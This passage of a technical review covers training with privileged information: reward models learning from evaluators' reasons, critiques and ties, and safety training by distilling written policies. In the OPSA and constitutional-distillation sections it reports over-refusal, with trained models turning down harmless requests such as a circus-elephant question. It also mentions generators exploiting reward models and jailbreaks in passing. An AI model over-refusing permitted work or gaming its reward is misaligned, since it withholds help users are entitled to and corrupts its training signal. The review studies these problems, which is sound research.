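| Whether the label is wrong | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.4 | 53.6 |
| The training label, right or wrong | 38.3 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| The wrong label if there is one, otherwise nothing | 67.8 | 89.3 | 67.4 | 56.5 |

Two versions of z differ by 40 points on CIFAR-10N, which the architecture cannot explain. When z always contains the label, the head that receives z can predict every label without using the photograph, and the shared layers learn little. When z contains only the wrong labels, the head can use z to memorise the mistakes but must still use the photograph for everything else. The shortcut is therefore useful on mislabelled examples but harmful on correctly labelled ones.

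The last signal and the one that marks wrong labels both require the correct labels, which a developer with noisy data does not have. Real information about annotators helped on two of the four datasets. It did not help on the other two, where the records contained only averages over batches of photographs.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tried ordinary distillation with each version of z. On CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the student's accuracy varied by at most 1.3 points across the four versions. This fits the result for linear models that a teacher with x and z adds nothing without unlabelled data. However, these experiments used neural networks, and distillation was less stable on ImageNet-PI.

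In preference data, an evaluator's identity or the time spent on a comparison could play the same role and reduce the damage from accidental clicks. This information would not help with the dose data, where every verdict is correct. If a reward model is given a written reason during training that begins "Answer A is better because", it can take the verdict from those words and learn little about the answers.

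### Reading the signal or predicting it

The alternative is to make the model predict z. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar et al., 2020) compared reading z as an input with learning to predict it, on tasks such as recognising crops from satellite images, where z might be climate data. Unlike privileged information in the strict sense, z was also available at test time, so the model could still read it. Reading z improved accuracy under familiar conditions but could reduce it under new ones. Learning to predict z from x was less accurate under familiar conditions but more accurate under new ones.

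A model that reads z can fail in a new region where z varies more. If a linear model's weight on z is wrong by 0.1, this adds 0.01 to the squared error when z has a variance of 1. If the variance rises to 100 in the new region, the same mistake adds 1.

A model that instead predicts z has to find the features of x that z depends on. Xie and colleagues prove that if the label depends on x through those same features, and there are far fewer of them than inputs, learning them by predicting z does at least as well on average as ignoring z, however the inputs shift. The proof assumes linear models and unlimited unlabelled examples of x and z from both the familiar and the new conditions.

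In-N-Out combines both uses of z. One model takes z as an input and labels extra examples from familiar conditions. A second model learns to predict z under all conditions, then trains on the original and added labels, and makes its final predictions without z. On two satellite tasks, this improved accuracy over training without z by 1% to 2% under familiar conditions and by 2% to 3% under new ones. Having examples from the new conditions when learning to predict z was crucial. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Learning Using Privileged Information* also finds that side information can help a model adapt to new conditions. Its approach relaxes the usual requirement that the old and new inputs overlap, but requires collecting more variables in training.

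Predicting explanations can also help when more than one rule fits the training data. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) reports that agents trained to predict explanations could avoid relying on a confounded feature that coincided with the right one throughout training. In tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, explanations of objects' properties helped more than explanations of rewards, though both were better than none. When agents had to experiment to find out what mattered, only explanations of rewards led to any learning on the hard levels, and adding property explanations improved the results further.

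An explanation can separate two rules only if it varies in a way that the verdict does not. Suppose one comparison in the dose data pairs a 60-word answer that doses by weight with a 20-word answer that does not, and another pairs a 150-word answer that doses by weight with a 100-word answer that does not. The longer answer wins both times, so a reward model could predict both the verdict and the reason "the winner doses by weight" from length alone. But if it has to predict whether each answer doses by weight, no length cutoff will work, because the 60-word answer does and the 100-word answer does not.

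A pretrained language model may have another advantage that these theories leave out. It already associates the phrase "doses by weight" with certain kinds of text, so it may connect the reason to the right part of an answer even when the answer's length would fit the data equally well.

### Predictions for alignment signals

Learning to predict evaluators' reasons should help a reward model most when the same few standards recur. It should help more on tests that separate those standards from shortcuts than on cases like those in training. A model that instead reads the reasons during training, but doesn't have them afterwards, should do worse than one trained on verdicts alone whenever the reasons reveal the verdict. Reasons that justify a bias, such as calling every longer answer "more thorough", should strengthen that bias. If reasons that cite an irrelevant standard work equally well,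 the benefit doesn't come from the content of the reasons.

A critique describes one response, so it can mention faults in a winning answer and strengths in a losing one. Critiques should therefore be better than rationales at distinguishing between rules that fit the same verdicts, unless they only restate which response won. An assistant writes its answer before it is critiqued, so critiques should teach it to avoid faults that recur across many answers, but not one-off mistakes that the prompt gives no reason to expect.

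A single set of written principles is the same for every example, so it cannot identify an example or reveal its label. A student should be able to learn the resulting behaviour without guessing hidden facts, but only as well as the teacher follows the principles it is given. Fu and colleagues' method differs because it gives the teacher separate instructions for harmful and benign requests, which tell it the type of request. The student should learn this distinction well for clear cases and mix the two behaviours on borderline ones. If the student did well only on familiar prompts, that would suggest it had learned a shortcut instead of the principles.

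A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed, so a probe that reads them from a fixed copy of the model provides something close to a noisy label. The student should learn any probe errors that are predictable from the text. The theories above treat z as fixed, but training can change the activations of the model being trained. A probe on that model should therefore become less accurate as training rewards the model for good readings, especially if the training signal passes directly through the probe.

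## Do evaluators' reasons and critiques help reward models generalize?

In the dose data, the correct answer is always the longer one, so the verdicts are consistent with a preference for either correctness or length. We can state the problem exactly using a preference model with only two features.

### Many scoring rules fit the same verdicts

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as

r = w_c · c + w_l · l,

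where c is 1 if the answer doses by weight and 0 if it does not, and l is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. In every training comparison, the correct answer leads by w_c + w_l, so the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on that sum. The table shows three ways to reach a sum of 4, with the probability that the model picks the correct answer.

| Weight on dosing | Weight on length | Long correct answer, short wrong one | Short correct answer, long wrong one |
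|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

All three rows fit the training data equally well, so which one the model learns depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent from zero raises each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two answers. Here both features differ by 1, so training produces the middle row. A feature that is easy to detect can get most of the weight. If the model's representation made length differ by 3 units instead, the weights would be 0.4 for dosing and 1.2 for length, and the model would pick a short correct answer over a long wrong one only 4% of the time.

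The problem can arise even when the correlation is imperfect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe a result for simplified models in which training puts weight on irrelevant features when they predict the winner or correlate with the features that decide it, even with unlimited comparisons from the same source. Hwang and colleagues saw something similar with simulated robots, where raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely improved a reward model trained on verdicts alone.

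If the evaluator gives a reason, such as "it doses by weight", the developer can require the dosing term to predict the verdict by itself and penalise any difference between the two answers in the rest of the score. That penalty is w_l², which is zero only when length has no weight, so only the first row remains. This assumes the developer knows which part of the model represents dosing, but a neural network has no labelled part for it.

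### A reason as a direction

ReCouPLe, the method Hwang and colleagues propose, finds that part by turning the reason into a direction in the reward model's representation space. It splits each option's representation into the part along this direction and the remainder, and scores the two separately. One loss term requires the part along the reason to predict the verdict. In the strict version, another term penalises any difference between the two options' remainder scores, like w_l² above. A looser version requires only that the two options' scores differ more along the reason than in the remainder. A further term stops the part along the reason from accounting for the whole score.

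Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each training task the larger cube was always the same colour, but it was red in some tasks and blue in others. The stated reason was always that the cube is larger. They then swapped the colours. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the swapped comparisons, averaged over the tasks. The models received either numerical descriptions of the scene or camera images.

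| Training | Numerical, two tasks | Numerical, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Reason as an extra prediction target | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

Before the swap, nearly all the methods were close to perfect, so an ordinary test would have missed these differences. The method in the second row rewards the reason's direction for predicting the verdict but doesn't penalize the rest of the score, and it helps much less. When Hwang and colleagues removed the penalty on the rest of the score from ReCouPLe, its average in the two-task numerical setting fell from 87.2% to 72.6%. Penalizing other explanations seems to matter more than rewarding the stated one.

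A reason given in only one task does not stop the model from relying on colour, though. The network that produces the representation also learns, so it could place colour along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still satisfy every term in the loss. Colour fits poorly only when the same reason accompanies red cubes in one task and blue cubes in another. In the four-task numerical setting, reasons added only 1.4 points, perhaps because the variety of tasks had already raised the verdict-only model to 86.4%. In the dose data, the phrase "doses by weight" would be most useful if it also appeared with comparisons where length did not favour the correct answer.

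The strict version suits data in which one reason decides nearly every comparison. In a second set of image tasks, the evaluator gave four or five different reasons, and the misleading cue was the background colour. After the colours were swapped, the looser version scored 79.3% and 90.0% on the two tasks, while the verdict-only model scored 36.7% and 22.7%. Scores below 50% mean that the verdict-only model was relying on the background colour.

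Developers may not need a reason for every comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the strict version scored 78.3% on one swapped task, compared with 82.0% when every pair had a reason. Using sixteen different phrasings of the reason raised the score to 86.7%. But in these experiments, a program that knew the true reward produced all the verdicts and reasons. Human reasons can be wrong, and ReCouPLe would tie the reward score to a wrong reason as strongly as to a right one.

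### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

ReCouPLe uses reasons only in training, so they are privileged information in the strict sense. Much recent work instead trains generative reward models, language models that write a comparison of the two answers before giving a verdict. These models also lack the evaluators' reasons in use, but they can base the verdict on their own written comparison. This resembles Vapnik and Izmailov's knowledge transfer, in which the student first predicts the teacher's description and then uses that prediction to decide.

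A written reason also lets researchers check whether a correct verdict was reached on the right grounds. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The evaluator prefers one of two replies because it is more sympathetic, and the reward model picks the same reply because it has bullet points.

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models that were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons with written reasons. RRM-32B chose the right answer 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. But in 59% of its correct verdicts, RRM-32B gave a reason that missed the real grounds, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When each model supplied the reward for training the same assistant, the reward rose with both models. The assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained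 with RRM-32B got much worse.

Only two reward models were compared, and they also differ in size and training, so this does not prove that bad reasons caused the decline. The measure is also weakened because Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference reasons and graded the results. It prepared the reasons by merging evaluators' comments on HelpSteer3 and by writing reasons to fit known verdicts on two other datasets. Its own share of wrong reasons was the lowest of any model, at 1.6% to 5.6%, perhaps partly because it was agreeing with itself.

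### Rewarding the verdict and the reason together

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models' reasons matched human-written ones. They used GPT-5 to split each evaluator's comments into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds the 100-character limit". Another model then matched these points one to one with the reward model's reasons. Their metric, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the reward model's reasons match. The best models they tested matched only about 40%.

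In one example, the evaluator chose between two sets of short advertisements. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right set. The explanation from o3 pointed out that the other set broke the character limit and left out the product's name, and it gave three of the evaluator's four reasons. The explanation from o3-mini gave none of them, instead praising the winning set's emoji and its heading, which merely claimed to respect the limit.

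Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models with the reward

R = V · (1/H) · Σ_k P_k · M_k.

V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and H is the number of human points. M_k is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of its first k reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the model lists three reasons. If the first and third match, a correct verdict scores (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third match, it scores 0.29, so the scoring encourages putting the most important reasons first.

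The reward needs to cover both the reasons and the verdicts. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to list good reasons and then give verdicts that contradicted them. When they rewarded only the verdicts, the reasons got worse, and the share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to 0.05%.

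The combined reward also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge comparisons, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% with verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors despite differences in style, it scored 86.7% with the combined reward and 83.6% with verdicts alone. An assistant trained with a larger reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing when that reward model was trained with the combined reward, and 62.0% when it was trained with verdicts alone. On hard prompts the difference was only two points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

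The reasons transferred less well. On HelpSteer3, the combined reward raised rationale consistency from 25.1% to 37.2%, while verdict-only training lowered it to 21.1%. On creative-writing comparisons by different evaluators, the combined reward raised consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8%, so training on reasons mostly prevented a decline in the new domain.

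Lai and colleagues tested a similar reward, which is given only if the verdict is correct and the reason matches the reference. With a 14-billion-parameter model, 29.2% of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had wrong reasons, compared with 46.9% after verdict-only training. Accuracy improved by 0.8 points there, by 3.9 on a second benchmark and not at all on a third. They also report that training with these reward models produced better assistants, which fits their argument that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when an assistant is trained to maximise its score.

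### From a few critiques to many verdicts

Written critiques are expensive, so most preference data have none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, combined 12,000 comparisons that had human critiques with 48,000 that had only verdicts. Two helper models work during training and play no part afterwards. The first writes a list of the points that a good critique of these particular answers should cover. The second marks each point as covered, missing or misstated in the reward model's critique. With m points covered, u missing and e misstated, the critique scores

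q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

If a critique covers two of four points, omits one and misstates one, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. A verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of q if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong.

The first helper trains on the human critiques and then on the other 48,000 comparisons, where its reward is higher when its list gives higher scores to critiques that led to the correct verdict. EnGRICH also uses the lists as privileged information in the strict sense. If all the reward model's attempts at a comparison are wrong, it revises one of them using the list and the marks, but without the correct verdict. If the revision reaches that verdict, the model trains to write the revised critique from the question and answers alone.

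Li and colleagues tested two models on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, in percent.

| Training | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Gemma, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdicts only, all 60,000 comparisons | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency, the 12,000 with critiques | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH, all 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

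Rationale consistency, the approach from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did no better here than training on verdicts. But it used only 12,000 comparisons instead of 60,000, so the reasons may have made up for most of the missing verdicts. A verdict-only run on the same 12,000 comparisons would test this, but the published results do not include one.

Li and colleagues removed parts of EnGRICH to see which ones mattered. When they scored Gemma's critiques only on the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, Gemma's average was 67.4%, the same as with verdicts alone. When the first helper stopped learning after its initial training on human critiques, the average was 66.7%. The human critiques therefore helped only when the helper could use verdicts to adapt the critiques' standards to the rest of the data. Performance still rose as the number of human critiques increased from none to 12,000,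 so the critiques did contribute.

The improvement carried over to an assistant trained with the Gemma reward models. On a test of following precise instructions, the assistant scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only reward model and 87.1% with EnGRICH.

### Reasons inferred from the verdict

Another way to avoid the cost of human reasons is to have a model reconstruct them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, treat the reason as a hidden variable that explains an observed preference between two images. If x is the request with its images, y the verdict and z the reason, then

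log P(y | x) ≥ E_q[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x)).

Here q is a teacher that writes reasons when given the verdict, E_q averages over those reasons, and P is the student, which must write reasons without being given the verdict. Raising the right-hand side makes the observed verdicts more probable. The first term is high when the verdict follows from the reason. The second term penalises reasons the student would be unlikely to produce from the images alone, which limits the imitation gap.

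A 32-billion-parameter teacher model writes a reason for each known verdict, then tries to recover the verdict from the reason without seeing the verdict. The method discards the 28% of reasons that fail this test and trains an 8-billion-parameter student model on the rest. This filter removes reasons that contradict the verdict, but a reason that simply names the winner would pass, even if the evaluator's real reason was different.

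The student agreed with human preferences more often than its teacher did on all five tests, by 0.1 to 3.8 points. It also beat a student trained on the teacher's unaided judgments by 4.7 to 17.3 points. The second comparison doesn't isolate the value of reasons, because the teacher's unaided judgments contained no human verdicts. A student trained on the same human verdicts without reasons would have been a better control.

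RationalRewards was also useful for training image generators. Using it as the reward raised one generator's score on a prompt-following benchmark from 61.0 to 70.3. Using the larger teacher as judge raised the score to 66.5, while an existing reward model that gives only a number lowered it to 60.1. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model is harder for a generator to exploit when it has to justify its scores. The results are consistent with this, but the reward models also differed in size and training data.

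### A fast judge taught by a slow one

Writing a reason for every score is slow, and training an assistant or an image generator can require millions of scores. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) returns to using reasons only during training. A 27-billion-parameter teacher examines an image, writes out its reasoning and assigns a probability to each possible score. A 9-billion-parameter student learns to match those probabilities without reading or writing any reasoning, by minimizing the forward KL divergence between the two distributions over scores.

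The teacher's reasoning is privileged information, but unlike a patient's hidden record, it comes from the image and request that the student also sees. The student could therefore, in principle, reach the same judgment without guessing.

| Reward model | Agreement with people | Tokens written per score |
|---|---|---|
| 27-billion teacher, with reasoning | 89.6% | not reported |
| 9-billion, trained on human scores | 74.6% | 1 |
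| 9-billion, trained to reason for itself | 84.0% | about 750 |
| 9-billion, trained on the teacher's grading of its reasoning | 83.1% | about 750 |
| 9-billion, trained on the teacher's score probabilities | 88.6% | 1 |

Training the student to match the teacher's judgment worked better than training it to reason like the teacher. But the teacher is three times larger than the student, and Jin and colleagues did not train a student on the scores of an equally large teacher that gave no reasoning, so some of the gain may come from the teacher's size and its training on score differences. Their test images also came from the same annotation process as the training data, so the high agreement is not evidence that the student avoids shortcuts.

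One of Jin and colleagues' baselines used reasons that another model had written after the fact. These reasons raised the 9-billion-parameter model's agreement on pairs from 74.6% to 78.2%, but the rank correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.49 to 0.43. The 27-billion-parameter model improved on both measures. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their own teacher's score sometimes depends only weakly on the reasoning it wrote.

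### When learning to explain makes shortcuts worse

An earlier study was less encouraging. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six language models of 140 to 774 million parameters to give an answer and then a human-written reason for it. Because the answer came first, the reason could influence it only through training.

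One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" often signal a contradiction, so models can use them as shortcuts. Ross and colleagues tested the models on hard cases, where the shortcuts point to the wrong answer. With 1,000 training examples, reasons raised the accuracy of one of the larger models on these cases by 2.0 points. Shuffling the reasons among examples lowered it by 2.5 points, which suggests that their content mattered. With more data, however, training on reasons often made models rely more on shortcuts, and the smallest model lost up to 4.5 points on the hard cases.

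The type of reason also mattered. On commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right improved accuracy on the hard cases by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong reduced it by 3.7 points. This goes against the expectation that critiques of losing answers should be especially informative, though multiple-choice options are quite different from two long replies.

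These models are tiny by current standards, and within each model family, the larger ones usually benefited more. A later study, *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), suggests that the training method also matters. It finds that only some ways of training on reasons beat training on labels alone when the finished model answers directly, and that the method has to keep teaching the label itself. The failure of the reasons-only reward also suggests that training on reasons alone is not enough.

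### Ties instead of reasons

Reasons are not the only way to separate dosing from length. Tie training adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in an irrelevant feature, and labels either one as the winner at random. In the dose example, a developer could pad a correct answer with extra words and pair it with the original. The two answers differ only in length, so the expected loss on the pair is

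−½ [log σ(w_l) + log σ(−w_l)], where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)).

This is smallest when w_l is zero. If w_l is 2, the model gives the longer answer an 88% chance of winning, but that answer wins in half the labels, so training reduces w_l. Training then raises w_c to fit the original comparisons, which returns the weights to those in the first row of the table.

Moya and colleagues study which ties to use when training an assistant directly on comparisons. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so they recommend choosing the ties whose scores differ most. They prove that this choice is best on average for a developer who sees only the scores, though only for simplified models and under assumptions about how the ties vary. In experiments that included language models, ties selected this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number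 of randomly chosen ties.

Tie training can reduce the weight on any irrelevant feature that varies within the ties, even one nobody has identified, whereas a reason helps only if the model connects it to the right feature. Tie training still requires someone to judge that two answers are equally good, which is easy when one is a padded version of the other and much harder when they give different career advice. If the evaluator overrates confident answers, some of the supposed ties will pair a confident answer with a better one, and training on them will teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

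## Can written principles be trained in by showing them only to the teacher?

Reasons and ties both require someone to examine particular pairs of answers, but a written principle covers many cases at once. "Do not recommend a dose without the facts it depends on" applies to fever medicine, sleeping pills and drugs not yet invented. A developer can put such principles in a model's prompt every time it runs, or show them only to a teacher and train the student to act as if it had read them.

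A teacher that sees only the principles knows nothing about the individual case that the student doesn't, so the imitation gap should be small.

### From prompts to training

Researchers call this practice context distillation. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) cites two early uses in alignment. In 2021, Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless into a model. They trained the model to give the same token probabilities on existing text without the prompt as it gave with it. Meta later used a newer form of the method in the safety training of Llama 2. In this form, the model writes answers with the principles in its prompt and is then trained to produce the same answers without them. According to *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language*, earlier work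 of this kind mostly used fixed instructions and assumed a large supply of data.

OpenAI extended the idea to reasoning models in December 2024 with deliberative alignment. Acting as the teacher, a model read the relevant safety policy, reasoned about how it applied to a request, and answered. A judge model that could also read the policy selected the good responses. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on both the reasoning and the answers. Because the reasoning discussed the policy, the model learned what the policy said as well as how to behave. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, OpenAI again used the policy as privileged information, giving it to a judge that scored new responses.

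*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen application team and two other institutions, explains why a company might train a model directly on a policy. New safety requirements often arrive as regulations or usage guidelines, before anyone has collected examples of good answers. A policy kept in the prompt also becomes less reliable as it gets longer, and it remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful requests succeeded 31.5% of the time without the policy, 19.3% with the policy in the prompt, and 7.0% after on-policy self-distillation from a teacher that had read it. The student may have done better than the original model with the policy in its prompt because the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's during training.

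### OPSA and the teacher flip rate

Fu and colleagues designed OPSA to reduce the safety tax, the loss of general ability that safety training can cause. OPSA uses on-policy self-distillation with a frozen teacher. The teacher reads an instruction favouring refusal when a request is harmful and one favouring helpfulness when it is harmless. The loss is an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

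The teacher has no reference answer, so it is useful only if the instruction changes its behaviour. Fu and colleagues measure this before training with the teacher flip rate:

TFR(c) = (harmful requests answered unsafely without c but safely with c) / (all harmful requests),

where c is a candidate instruction. If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely, and an instruction makes 45 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 45%. The measure ignores any answers that the instruction makes worse. It also can't exceed the model's original rate of unsafe answers, so it is suitable for comparing instructions on one model but not for comparing models.

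Fu and colleagues generated 30 instructions that varied in strength, length, framing, specificity and style, and chose the one with the highest flip rate. To check the measure, they trained three models with each of three instructions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher flip rates led to fewer harmful answers after training, with no matching rise in refusals of harmless requests. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the agreement across three models is encouraging, but it comes from only nine combinations of model and instruction.

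They compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, a recent method closer to the context distillation that Meta used. ThinkSafe has the model write safe answers while reading a refusal instruction, filters out unsafe ones, and trains the model to reproduce the rest without the instruction. In the table below, the safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless requests. The reasoning score is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

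| Model | Safety: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 59.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | 55.8 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 70.4 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 8 billion | 67.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

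OPSA's largest gains over ThinkSafe were on the two smallest models, at 8.85 points for the DeepSeek model and 5.49 for the Qwen model. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, harmful answers fell from 13.8% with ThinkSafe to 3.9% with OPSA, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.6% to 11.9%, a trade-off the combined score does not show. All five models refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests before safety training and between 4% and 12% after OPSA.

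The theory of averaged teachers may explain some of these refusals, because the teacher's instruction indicates whether a request is harmful. Suppose the teacher refuses 95% of the time with the instruction for harmful requests and 2% of the time with the one for harmless requests. If 80% of the training requests that look a certain way are harmful, the ideal forward-KL student refuses 76% of all requests that look that way, including the harmless ones.

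Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to training on the student's own responses. They found that the teacher and the untrained student disagreed most in the first ten tokens of a response, especially over openings such as "Sure" and "Here". ThinkSafe gives these tokens no more weight than any others, and it removed less of the disagreement. But OPSA also differs from ThinkSafe in using full token probabilities, a specially selected instruction, and a separate instruction for harmless requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

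### When the principles make the teacher worse

OPSA's instructions were selected for their effect on the teacher. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) simply gave the teacher a set of principles. This constitution defined harm and had separate instructions for high-risk and manageable requests. They used reverse KL to train the student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes images as well as text.

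On the BeaverTails-V test, judges compared each of the student's answers with one from the original model, so an unchanged model would score 50%. After training, the student won 64.5% of comparisons on safety but only 25% on helpfulness. When a user asked about training elephants for circuses, the original model described the methods and explained why experts consider them abusive. The trained student said it couldn't help, briefly condemned the practice and offered to suggest reputable sources.

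The student had not copied the constitution's wording. Wen and colleagues found that the privileged text and the response never shared more than 8% of the distinct words in the two combined. In mathematics, by contrast, some students refer to a reference solution they have never seen. The student became less helpful because of the teacher, which wrote shorter, more cautious and less varied answers when it read the constitution. Reverse KL penalised the student for writing anything else. The student could imitate these answers well, so the loss of helpfulness was not an imitation gap.

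Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain preserved most of the helpfulness, with a win rate of 45.9%, but the safety win rate was only 50.8%. Replacing the constitution with a model answer did worse on both, with win rates of 44.7% for safety and 14.4% for helpfulness.

Wen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose a model's representation has one direction, s, for unsafe content and another, h, for expressiveness, meaning the length and variety of answers. A worked solution pulls the student towards a target, but a constitution mainly pushes it away from a boundary. If the penalty for unsafe content has slope g along s and is flat along h, the steepest way to reduce it changes the two coordinates in proportion to

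Δs = −g / (1 − ρ²) and Δh = ρg / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. If the directions are at right angles, ρ is zero and expressiveness doesn't change. If ρ is −0.5, each unit of movement away from unsafe content costs half a unit of expressiveness.

This derivation assumes that ρ is negative, and its conclusion depends on how expressiveness is measured. When two axes are not at right angles, a point's coordinate along h differs from its projection onto h, which is how far it extends in that direction. The change in the projection is Δh + ρΔs, which is always zero here. The geometry illustrates how two goals can interfere, but it doesn't prove that safety must reduce expressiveness. The shorter, more cautious answers that Wen and colleagues observed from the teacher are better evidence.

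Their remedy, COPSD, first trains the teacher with the constitution always in its prompt. The teacher learns to reproduce the original model's answers to ordinary requests, so that the constitution no longer changes its style. For safety requests, it learns from answers by frontier models that were also given the constitution. Judges filter these answers, the original model rewrites them in its own style, and the researchers sample them to match that model's usual range of lengths. On-policy distillation then proceeds as before, with the constitution visible only to the teacher.

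The most informative comparison is with a teacher that did not have the constitution during its own training or while teaching. The table shows percentage win rates against each original model on BeaverTails-V.

| Model | Safety, no constitution | Safety, COPSD | Helpfulness, no constitution | Helpfulness, COPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.1 | 77.8 | 62.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.2 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 93.3 |
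| InternVL-3.5-8B | 79.3 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 82.5 |

The constitution seems to have helped both Qwen models considerably and the InternVL model less. COPSD also preserved more general ability than reinforcement learning did. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% before training, 72.7% after COPSD and 57.3% after GRPO with a reward for safety and helpfulness.

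The results depend on how the teacher is prepared. Leaving out the original model's own answers reduced the MathVista score to 64.6%, and training the teacher for five passes through the data instead of two cut the student's safety win rate from 77.8% to 55.7%. COPSD is also less simple than training from principles alone, since it needs stronger models to supply good answers.

PolicyAlign also used reverse KL, but without an obvious collapse. Its 7-billion-parameter student complied with 88.8% of harmless requests, down from 94.4%, and its mathematics score hardly changed. Training lasted only 50 steps, which may have limited the damage. But compliance rates and exam scores can stay high while a model's explanations get shorter. Wen and colleagues detected that loss by comparing whole answers.

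### Choosing what to learn from the teacher

A principle changes the responses to some requests much more than others. PolicyAlign has a strong language model write requests that would violate the policy, then keeps those where the policy most changes the response. It scores each request by taking the student's average log-probability per token for the student's own answer and subtracting the student's average for the teacher's answer. A high score means the student would be unlikely to write the teacher's answer. With the same amount of training, selecting requests this way increased the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of resisting attacks from 74.1% to 87.6% on one test and from 72.0% to 84.2% on another.

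The teacher's help also varies within a response. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) cut off the student's answers to harmful requests at different lengths and had the teacher continue them. The longer the student's text, the less often the teacher brought the answer back to safety. A teacher shown the principles can therefore still give bad guidance late in an unsafe answer. EOPSA starts with short responses and lengthens them only when the teacher can bring at least 75% of them back to safety.

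Liu and colleagues also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference between teacher and student, but 71% of those tokens concerned grammar, style or task details rather than safety. EOPSA uses a word list to train only on tokens where the teacher turns towards refusal, considers risks or names a harm. These include places where the teacher would write "Wait", so the student learns to hesitate more. In mathematics, by contrast, showing the teacher worked solutions often suppresses such expressions of doubt.

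On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EOPSA trained on about seven tokens per response, compared with nearly 800 for OPSA. The share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 88.7% to 91.2%, refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.6% to 6.2%, and the reasoning score rose from 59.9% to 61.7%. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, safety and reasoning improved but refusals of harmless requests increased slightly.

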